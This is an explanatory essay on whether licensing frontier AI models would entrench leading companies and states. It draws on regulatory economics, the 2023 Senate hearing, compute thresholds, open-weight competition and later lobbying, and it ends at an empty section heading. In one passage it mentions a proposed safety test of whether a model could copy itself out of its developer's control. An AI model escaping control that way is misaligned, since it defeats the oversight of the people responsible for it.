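# Licensing of frontier AI and the entrenchment of leading companies and states

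## What a frontier AI licence is and how it could protect incumbents

A frontier AI licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, releases or exports a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. An authority can refuse or withdraw the licence. Governments already license banks, nuclear reactors and the sale of drugs. Proposals to do the same for AI multiplied after May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to license powerful models.

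Supporters of licensing want someone to check a dangerous model before it reaches the public. Critics reply that the check would most burden companies that have not yet reached the frontier. An incumbent is a company or state already active at the frontier when a rule takes effect, and an entrant is one that tries to get there afterwards. A licence entrenches incumbents if they keep their lead for longer than they would have without it. Critics often call the barrier that a licence creates for entrants a moat.

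Licensing could also entrench leading countries, which is a separate worry from entrenching leading companies. A rule could shield American companies from American start-ups without slowing China, or hold China back without reducing competition among American companies.

### What a licence can cover

A government can require a licence for a developer, a training run, a release or an export. Licensing developers resembles licensing doctors, because the authority judges whether an organisation is fit to do the work at all. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a US Senate bill of this kind from 2023. The bill would have required online platforms, including generative AI services, to hold a licence to operate once their user numbers and sales passed a set level.

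Under most proposals, a developer would need a licence to release a model. It would train the model, show that it meets safety standards and only then offer it widely, much as a drug company does with a new medicine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed proposal, gives reasons to require a licence sooner, before the training run. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and test them on a small scale well before launch, and some models may never go on sale because their developers use them to make something else. A training licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before the run begins. Aviation provides a precedent, since the United States requires a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. An export licence is narrower, since it covers one transaction, such as a shipment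 of chips to a named buyer.

The stage at which a company needs a licence affects competition because it determines how much the company has spent by the time the authority decides. If the authority refuses a training licence, the company loses the cost of applying, but if it refuses a release licence, the company also loses the cost of the model.

Registration requires a developer to notify an authority that has no power to refuse. But American pesticide "registration" is effectively a licence because, as Guha and colleagues point out, it ends in a decision to approve or reject based on costs and benefits. In an audit, an examiner checks a developer's models or practices against a standard. An audit doesn't block a developer by itself, although a licensing authority may require a clean one before granting a licence. Under liability rules, a developer needs nobody's permission, but courts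 can make it pay if its model does damage.

The day after Altman's testimony, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that he preferred registration plus liability for actual harm, so that businesses would not have to clear hurdles before reaching customers. But *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, warns that many of the concerns about licensing, including the burden on developers with few resources, also apply to registration, disclosure and audits. A licence also makes developers wait for a decision and risk being refused.

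### The frontier in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their nearest challengers include the makers of open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and looking for the first day on which a public proprietary model had matched it.

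On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because the released model's score is fixed. The real gap may be larger, since the leading companies may have had stronger unreleased models.

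Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, and its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, shows closed models in the top four places of a general ranking on 1 September and open models in the next four.

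The followers are two to seven months behind the leaders, depending on the date of the comparison and the test used. A licensing office could easily take that long to respond to an applicant.

### How a licence could protect leading companies

The most familiar mechanism is fixed cost. Tests, paperwork and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a model earns ten million dollars or ten billion, so a large company spreads the expense over more sales. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the costs of approval far more easily than a start-up can. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law paper, calls the barrier insurmountable for many would-be entrants. Neither estimates the cost of approval, which leaves a gap in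 the argument, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a licence might add little to the total.

Delay may matter more. Gans expected start-ups to have trouble raising money if their product first had to pass through an approval process of uncertain length. He also saw that a start-up facing this delay could instead sell itself to a company that already holds a licence, though the delay would lower its sale price. The new product would then reach the market without adding a competitor.

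Developers revise their models often, which makes the problem worse, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a revision must be before the developer has to apply again. They also expect more models to meet the licensing criteria as training gets cheaper, which could overwhelm the office that handles applications.

Delay favours incumbents when the leader's current model stays on sale while the follower waits for a licence. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had had to wait six months for clearance, with Claude Fable 5.1 already on the market, its lag of 64 days would have grown to about eight months. But if every developer waits six months for every model, the gap between them stays the same.

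A licence could also protect incumbents through the discretion it gives the regulator. Engineers can design a crash test because they know what a car is for, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good approval criteria without knowing the application. Loose criteria leave more to officials' judgement, which is likely to favour companies with experienced lawyers and a long record at the agency. But officials can also use that discretion against a leading company. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an approval body for AI would punish companies that are out of political favour. Discretion protects well-connected companies, whether or not they have the best models.

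Lawmakers may also exempt products already on the market so that people can keep using them. The incumbent can then sell its model without applying or waiting, while an entrant with an equally good model must do both. An exemption that covered only named AI models would quickly lose its value. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. An exemption that also covered updates and successors would be much more valuable.

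The last mechanism is that whoever writes the standard will tend to write down what the leading companies already do, if only because those companies have the experience. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes that developers watch for new information about a model's capabilities after release and change its safeguards if necessary. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this overnight, but a developer who has published the weights cannot recall the copies. The requirement is quite sensible as a safety measure, yet it would exclude a whole class of competitors. This mechanism is the hardest to judge from outside, because the text of such a rule reveals very little about the motives behind it.

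### An invented example

The figures here are invented, and serve to show how these mechanisms compare in size. A company is deciding whether to build a frontier model and then apply for a licence to release it. V is the revenue it expects if it can sell at once, K the cost of the model, and L the cost of the licence. The chance of approval is p. The wait lasts T months, and d is the share of the value that the company keeps with each month of waiting, as better models come out elsewhere. The company enters if

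p × d^T × V > K + L

K and L appear in full because the company spends both before it knows the answer. Let V be $700 million, K $500 million and L $20 million.

| Case | Expected revenue | Cost | Does the company enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | $700 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Licence, certain and immediate | $700 million | $520 million | Yes |
| Six-month wait, d = 0.95 | $515 million | $520 million | No |
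| 70% chance of approval, no wait | $490 million | $520 million | No |
| Six-month wait and 70% chance | $360 million | $520 million | No |

The licence costs 4% as much as the model, and that cost alone doesn't change the outcome. Waiting six periods does, because revenue shrinks by 5% each period and more than a quarter of it is lost (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). A 30% risk of refusal also changes the outcome.

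*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that the government subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. If it pays the $20 million, entering the market becomes narrowly worthwhile for the company with the six-month wait, which can expect $515 million against a cost of $500 million. The company with the 70% chance still stays out. An earlier licensing decision would help it more. If the authority decides before training starts, the company risks only the $20 million, even without a subsidy, and its expected gain is 0.7 × ($700 million − $500 million) − $20 million, or $120 million.

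For a developer whose model costs $1 million, L alone is prohibitive because it is twenty times the cost of the model. This is the argument for a threshold, a level of computing power, capability or company size below which nobody needs a licence. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says thresholds based on computing power keep the burden on the large companies that can best bear it. The European Union's AI Act does not license models, but it uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify those that carry extra duties.

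Caputo also explains that such a threshold may stop tracking what it should, because developers have found ways to improve a model without a bigger initial training run, such as letting it reason at length before it answers. A threshold also doesn't help the company in the table, because it exempts developers who stay small, and an entrant is by definition trying to cross it.

Two other remedies are sunset clauses and open-access provisions. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, which limits how long any advantage can last. An open-access provision obliges a company to share technology, data or services with competitors in return for a licence, or a state to share them with other countries in return for their acceptance of restrictions. Open-access provisions lower K in the formula.

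### Why an incumbent might want a licence, and why a government might grant one

A company that foresees all this could welcome a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when such a rule would be profitable, using a model in which a dominant firm sets the price and small competitors take it as given. When costs rise for all of them, the small firms produce less or leave the market, their customers turn to the dominant firm, and it can charge more. The dominant firm profits if the price it can get for its old output rises by more than its own average cost. This is most likely when buyers have no substitute for the product.

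Raising rivals' costs, unlike cutting prices to ruin them, requires no period of losses. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leader. Critics of AI licensing tend to overlook that, under Salop and Scheffman's condition, a licence protects an incumbent well only if it also covers strong open-weight models from abroad. If customers can still download one, the fringe of smaller rivals does not shrink, and the incumbent has only raised its own costs.

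An older, broader theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that control over entry is worth more to an industry with political influence than cash, because new firms would arrive to share the cash. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek such control. One of his examples was American road haulage, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily even though their freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications arrived each year.

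Regulatory capture now means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Stigler made the stronger claim that the industry often had the regulator designed to serve it from the start.

Stigler thought there were limits to what an industry could gain from regulation. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received allocations equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Regulatory procedures also take up the industry's time and money, and give outsiders a voice in its affairs. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalised the idea in a model where the costs of using politics limit the gains even of the winning side. An AI licence with a generous exemption for small developers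 would be consistent with this version of the theory.

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle used laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how such a rule wins public support. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed them because the closures removed their legal competition. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and incumbents the bootleggers, though one company can be both. Lyons, who opposes licensing, does not doubt that Altman's fears are genuine.

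The rival public-interest theory, as Posner (1974) describes it in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, is that governments regulate because the public demands that they correct inefficient or unfair market practices. The theory is easy to apply to frontier AI, because a developer would bear only a fraction of the damage from a disaster and its customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model is safe.

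Posner still thought poorly of the public interest theory, because regulation did not cluster in the industries where markets worked badly and nobody had explained how the public's interest turns into a statute. He was nearly as critical of the idea of capture, which did not explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not prevent its creation, or which side an agency takes when it regulates industries that compete with each other. This second gap matters for AI, where closed developers, open-weight developers and chip makers want different things. According to *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, the economist Andrei Shleifer has more recently defended regulation on grounds of efficiency, arguing that its growth over the twentieth century provided a needed social control of business.

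None of this settles whether a given AI licence would serve the public or the incumbents. A leading company's request for one is weak evidence, because a company worried about AI's dangers and one trying to keep out competitors would both ask. The licence's provisions are better evidence. Exemptions for existing products and criteria copied from current practice suggest that it would serve incumbents, as Stigler's theory predicts, while help for newcomers suggests the opposite. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argues for licensing, accepts that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and says that those designing it should actively combat this.

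### How a licence could protect leading states

When licensing takes place between states, the party that decides on an application may be a competitor of the applicant. A treaty can also fix a cut-off date and grant privileges only to states that had the technology by then, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with 1 January 1967. A state that acquires the technology later has no chance of gaining those privileges, however trustworthy it becomes. The cut-off date keeps its effect over time, whereas a company's exemption for an existing AI model loses value as the model ages.

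An international licensing body could also give the leading states a veto over new entrants. Those states gain from keeping newcomers out, so they could refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to safety. States that make an essential input can also restrict entry without a treaty, by capping sales or refusing to sell. This raises K for the buyer or puts the project out of reach at any price. The United States announced such a rule in January 2025, sorting countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips.

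Guha and colleagues fear that licensing would concentrate economic power in a few large companies, and that it would also weaken the country that adopts it unless other countries restrain themselves in the same way. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. An American licence for publishing weights would bind Amazon, but the makers of Kimi could still publish in China. Such a licence might protect the three leading American companies from domestic challengers while leaving them more exposed to foreign ones.

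### What would have happened without the licence

Judging whether licensing entrenches incumbents means comparing the market with what it would have been without licensing. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the comparison is easy to get wrong in AI because the market tends towards concentration anyway. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is very expensive and each further use costs very little, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce, and early movers have an advantage if they keep investing.

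Vipra and Korinek listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main developers in 2023. The same three lead at the end of 2026, although Congress passed no licensing law in between. If it had passed one in 2023, many people would now blame the law for keeping those companies in the lead. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that competition behind the frontier is intense, as Vipra and Korinek expected.

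A rule's effect is better judged against the trend before it than by the ranking after it, but even the trend depends on who measures it. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the lag on AISI's cyber tests narrowed over roughly the same period. If a licence had come into force on 1 January 2026, critics could have cited Epoch AI's figures against it and supporters could have cited AISI's in its favour, even though both changes happened without a licence.

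A licence can also protect incumbents while their lead is shrinking, because the lead might have shrunk faster without it. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the lead before and after a known date when a licence began or ended, and from comparing companies or countries covered by a rule with similar ones it did not cover.

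## The 2023 calls for AI licences and the response to them

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Altman, the IBM executive Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that the idea of a licence met little resistance. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for that. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

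### What the companies and senators proposed

Altman wanted a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results.

He said the licence was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, researchers and open-source projects carried on under lighter rules. But he added that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", which he didn't specify, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

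When asked where the licensing threshold should be, Altman said that computing power was the easiest measure, but that the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offhand he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

Marcus also wanted a safety review before release, but he based the requirement on the number of users. He saw little harm in offering an unreviewed model to a million people, or even ten million, but a great deal in offering it to a hundred million. Such a rule would make entry much easier for new companies, which could launch a product, earn money and impress investors before they needed permission.

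Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The new body would inspect and test any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict the release of the model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, which the three men called burdensome. They also suggested that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, which would end competition at the frontier, or that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit would hold back the leaders and give followers time to catch up.

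Microsoft published a blueprint soon after the hearing. Axios reported in July 2023 that the company wanted a new agency to license only "highly capable" general-purpose models. Microsoft admitted that defining "highly capable" would be one of the first difficulties, and suggested using computing power as the measure until someone developed a better one.

In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal took up the idea. Hawley told Axios that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails that a company must accept to get its licence. He said a regime that only the largest corporations could comply with would "defeat the purpose". Blumenthal thought compliance could be kept within reach of smaller companies but did not say how. In a framework published on 7 September 2023, the two senators proposed a new oversight body with a public database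 of serious AI incidents. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI licensing regime, lists the framework among the public endorsements of licensing.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, was the fullest proposal of that summer. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though their employers did not necessarily endorse it. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI, and feared that requiring them for the models of 2023 would burden developers too much. They suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that would have cost around $100 million. They also warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. To counter this, they wanted the authorities to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and governments to support wide access to low-risk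 AI, though neither measure would help a company still waiting for its own licence.

This debate mainly concerned companies. Countries came up at the hearing chiefly as a worry about China. The first danger Altman saw in a new agency was that it might slow American industry while China or somebody else progressed faster. He also believed that the United States could use its power over the supply of chips to set standards other countries would have to work with. An American threshold could then become a barrier for foreign developers too. OpenAI did not say which states would run its international authority, or whether a country without a frontier developer would have any say in admitting new ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions in a footnote that leading countries could subsidise access to AI for developing ones in return for help against proliferation, an early version of an open-access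 provision.

### A divided industry

The large companies did not all want licensing. Montgomery told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. According to *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an Understanding AI newsletter article from the week of the hearing, IBM wanted to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, while Altman wanted to regulate the model itself. In July IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios. Like IBM, Google preferred the existing agencies to a single new one, and Meta had taken no position on licensing.

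IBM was a large company but not a leading developer of frontier models, so its opposition is unsurprising, since it might have had to apply for a licence. Google's position is harder to square with the view that licensing was a plot by incumbents, because Google was at the frontier and stood to gain from barriers to competitors. Opposing a new agency is not quite the same as opposing licences, and Google may have preferred regulators it already knew. Still, if licensing had clearly favoured the leading companies, all of them should have been asking for it.

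### Start-ups and other entrants

Gans expected licensing to push start-ups into selling themselves to incumbents, and said antitrust law could do nothing about a barrier put up by the government. He thought even an open debate about licences might scare off investors. Marcus also warned at the hearing that an agency could end up keeping out "the little players" while achieving nothing.

Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reported that the venture capitalist had an audience in Los Angeles shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" As evidence, Gurley cited Tropos, a company his firm had backed, whose equipment could provide free wireless internet across a city centre. He said that Verizon and Comcast had lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills to protect themselves from it. The example shows that incumbents can get laws passed against a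 newcomer, but those were not safety laws, so it provides little evidence about what a safety licence would do. Another venture capitalist, Marc Andreessen, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

Mollman notes that venture capitalists stand to gain if the start-ups they fund can challenge the leaders. Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus vouched for his sincerity. The effects of a licence cannot be inferred from either side's motives.

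Supporters of licensing usually reply to the start-up objection that small firms would fall below the threshold. This is true of most start-ups, because they build products on other companies' models and would never apply for a licence. Altman spoke warmly of the many new businesses using OpenAI's models, but those businesses are OpenAI's customers, and their success does not reduce its lead.

A second reply is that the cost of training already limits the frontier to a few companies. Altman said this himself, and Salvador put the cost of the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, projected to reach $1 billion by 2027. A licence would therefore exclude few companies that could otherwise have competed. But Elon Musk's xAI reached a valuation of $24 billion within about a year of its launch, and losing one entrant of that size would be a serious loss in a market with three or four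 leaders.

Compliance probably costs little compared with a training run, as defenders can also point out, but the wait can do more damage than the fee, and it would affect some companies more than others. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A rule that required six months of tests would have delayed OpenAI very little, while a competitor that had planned to launch after one month would have had to wait another five.

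*Certified Safe* gives the fullest answer on burdens for small firms. Salvador models the regime on US aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run above the threshold first obtains permission to train. During training, it agrees with the regulator on requirements and on the experiments that will show it has met them. It then runs the experiments and, if they succeed, receives a certificate that sets out how it may release the model. Salvador considers thirteen possible difficulties and grades most of them "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". Undue burdens on small firms and new entrants count as shallow, because few such firms would be above the threshold and the regulator could give them extra help and subsidies funded by industry fees.

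The design would help entrants because they would learn, before they finish paying for the model, what they have to prove. But the shallow grade seems too generous. Salvador cites evidence that regulators tend to approve experienced firms' products faster and ask them for less proof, and a subsidy wouldn't change that. Some of Salvador's own suggestions would make the problem worse. To save staff, the regulator might use automated tests from "more trusted developers", so an entrant could have to pass a test written by a competitor. The regulator might also go easier on firms with a good history, which an entrant doesn't have.

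Licensing could also cause delay, which Salvador grades as a deep problem when asking whether regulation would cost the United States its lead in AI. To show that approval can speed up, Salvador cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months is still longer than the gap between the leading AI models and their followers in late 2026. If delay could cost a country its lead, it could also ruin a company that has nothing on sale yet.

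Regulators may also find a concentrated industry convenient, so they could be comfortable with a frontier closed to new companies even if no company had lobbied them. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the danger of so few companies controlling AI, Altman replied that there were also benefits, because there would be fewer developers to watch. Salvador likewise sees the small number of firms as helpful, since each additional one makes supervision harder.

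### Open-weight models

Many critics expected licensing to affect open-weight models first, since nobody controls them once they are published. Axios reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's LLaMA model the "canary in the coal mine". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes its models, said his company could describe a model's limits and risks but couldn't know how everyone would use it.

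Gurley suspected that the leading companies were talking down open models because they feared the competition. Some evidence supports this. Wheeler (2024), in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, quotes the line "We have no moat" from a leaked Google email about open-source competitors. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained in March 2023 why the company no longer published its models, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected it to become one.

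Altman and Microsoft again pointed to the threshold, saying that open models below it could carry on as before. This reply is weaker for open models than for start-ups. *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that somebody could train an open model from just below the threshold to above it, and suggests minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold's computing power. The exemption would therefore be narrower for open developers than for closed ones. Above the threshold, Salvador would allow the regulator to demand emergency shutdown procedures and security at every site that houses the model, but a developer cannot guarantee either once the weights are available to download.

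The threshold reply has also become less convincing. In early 2024 Wheeler described open models as smaller and less powerful but "good enough" for many purposes. By December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best public model, so almost any threshold low enough to cover the leaders' models from that autumn would have covered that open model too. One can defend excluding open models on safety grounds, as Sutskever did, but anyone who does so accepts that the licence would exclude them.

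### Enforcement

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that licensing would fail to stop dangerous models and would still concentrate the industry. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models when they wrote, was trained on 384 chips over 60 days, at what they estimate was a cost of under $1 million.

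They also address the proposal to license only the most powerful models. This might be more practical, they say, but it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer cooperated, and it would gain a few years at most. Meanwhile, a handful of companies would supply everyone, so a single security flaw could expose thousands of applications, and a job applicant whom one model rated poorly might be turned down by every employer that used it.

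Salvador is more hopeful about catching secret training runs, because few data centres can handle a run of that size and cloud companies could be required to check their customers' identities. In *Certified Safe*, the harder problem is that a company could train a model legally and then use it internally without approval. That loophole would favour incumbents, which have the most research and products to use such a model on.

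An AI licence could protect those who hold one even if anybody can evade it, though these two claims by critics seem contradictory. Radio licensing had a similar effect. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, from 2013 to 2017, recalls shutting down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Such stations were cheap to set up and kept appearing, but they never had the reach of a licensed station. With AI, a criminal with a downloaded model can operate illegally, but a company that needs investors, business customers and a large data centre cannot. A licence could therefore stop lawful competitors and miss many of the people it was meant for.

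### Lawsuits instead of licences

Another complaint is that when a licensed product injures someone, the company can point to its licence, and a court may take that as proof that it was careful enough. Hawley told the witnesses in May that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that nobody was sure how existing law applied to AI, such as when it is used to mass-produce misinformation. Montgomery worried that companies might escape responsibility for the harm they were already doing.

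This is a good argument against replacing liability with a licence, but a government can have both, and by July Hawley himself was calling for a licensing regime. The effect of combining them depends on whether the law treats a licence as a defence in court. If it does, the small developers that the threshold exempts could be easier to sue than the large companies above it, because they would have no licence to show. Liability also favours large firms, since OpenAI or Google could survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up.

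### Licences as property: the case of radio

Wheeler has more experience of licensing than most of the other critics. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcast licences were supposed to prevent interference between stations and also to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. According to Wheeler, the industry got those other duties weakened or removed over the years, while the licences remained and came to protect their holders' businesses. The holders became rich and used their political influence to stay rich.

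The comparison with radio is imperfect. The number of radio licences is limited because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, and Wheeler says that AI algorithms are not scarce in this way. None of the 2023 proposals set a maximum number of licences, and any company that met the standard could in principle have one. An AI licence would be valuable property only to the extent that it was slow or difficult to get, since a buyer would be paying to avoid the delay or difficulty. Wheeler also observes that licence holders have a strong and lasting reason to lobby against the conditions of their licences, while the public takes little interest after the first few years. This observation applies more easily to AI.

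Wheeler would keep two of Altman's three ideas, the agency and the standards, and apply the standards to every developer without licensing any. His examples include Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC criteria because its electronics gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC regulated the signal, not the toy's design. But requiring a certificate before a product goes on sale is very close to requiring a licence to release it. Elmo's certificate didn't shield established toymakers from competition because any competent toymaker could get one, and nobody yet knows how to write a test for a general-purpose model that is as clear as a limit on radio signals.

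### When frontier capability becomes cheap

Most of the replies to the critics rely on the threshold, and the threshold relies on dangerous models being expensive. Salvador gives two rates of change. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every 8 months, and better chips halve the price of computing power about every 24 months. If a model costs C today, one with the same capability will cost, after t months,

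C × 2^(−t/8) × 2^(−t/24) = C × 2^(−t/6)

so the price halves every six months. Starting from $150 million in 2024, it falls to about $0.6 million after four years and about $37,000 after six. These results roughly match the projections Salvador quotes, which are $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

A regulator that set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 would then have three choices. The figures below for the first two choices apply the same rates to 2028.

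| Threshold | Cheapest project that needs a licence in 2028 | What the licence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^26 operations | About $38 million | Models as capable as those at the 2024 threshold, trained with 1/64 of the computing power |
| Stays at the 2024 level of capability | About $0.6 million | Only models below that level |
| Rises with the frontier | The price of a frontier model, perhaps $1 billion or more | Everything behind the frontier, including models that would have needed a licence in 2024 |

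Only the last of these reliably spares small firms. It makes sense if models are dangerous because they are new and nobody knows what they can do, but much less sense if the danger is a particular ability. One of Altman's two examples in the Senate was a model that helps to create new biological agents, and such a model would remain dangerous after better ones exist. To keep licensing it, the regulator would have to choose the second row and bring in companies with a budget of less than a million dollars, for which the licence might well cost more than the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers a formula that would lower the computing threshold as algorithms improve, which would also bring in small companies. Salvador grades this problem as deep and suggests tiers, with only a duty to report at the bottom and full certification at the top.

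*Frontier AI Regulation* also describes a threshold that could favour entrants. The regulator would require licences only for models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. Each time a leading company proved its model safe, everyone else could build up to that level without a licence, so incumbents would do the work of proving safety and their followers would benefit. However, a model that is weaker overall can still be dangerous in a new way, for instance because its developer used different data or a different algorithm. The regulator would have to decide which differences matter, and might need a good deal of confidential information to do so.

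## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for since 2023

After the 2023 hearing, OpenAI did not keep asking for licences or support bills that came close to requiring them. A leading developer that wanted licences as a barrier against competitors should have done both. OpenAI instead spent most of the next two years resisting binding rules, and the mandatory rules it called for in 2026 included no power to refuse a release. Anthropic has asked for a power to block dangerous models, but the bill it drafted would have made that power hard to use.

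### OpenAI in Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act began before Altman first testified. The Act places heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including an assessment before sale. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI successfully argued that its general-purpose systems did not belong in that category. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted this with the company's public calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, and that the law had changed a good deal since.

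The date partly excuses OpenAI, because ChatGPT did not exist in September 2022 and a company can honestly come to fear its technology more in eight months. But about a week after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The exemption also helped every other maker of general-purpose models, so it did nothing to keep entrants out.

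California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed. The bill was milder than what Altman had proposed in 2023, because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

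Makers of open-weight models thought SB 1047 would hurt them most. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objects that the bill required developers to monitor and control what others did with their models. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though a company that wanted protection from open-weight competitors had strong reason to support it.

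### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported him as saying that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". The question he was answering was slightly narrower. According to an automatic transcript by the note-taking app Coconote, he was asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. He answered, "I think that would be disastrous", and moved on to what it takes to build the best models.

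Altman was agreeing with an adjective in the question, which did not commit him to opposing a lighter form of approval. The question was also wrong about Europe, where general-purpose models need no approval. Still, he passed up an obvious chance to defend the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, quotes him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and reports a notable absence of references to safety.

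In between, Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and they wanted to hear about winning the AI race. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that an American licence would not have bound, had also published the weights of a model that performed about as well as the leading ones.

### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

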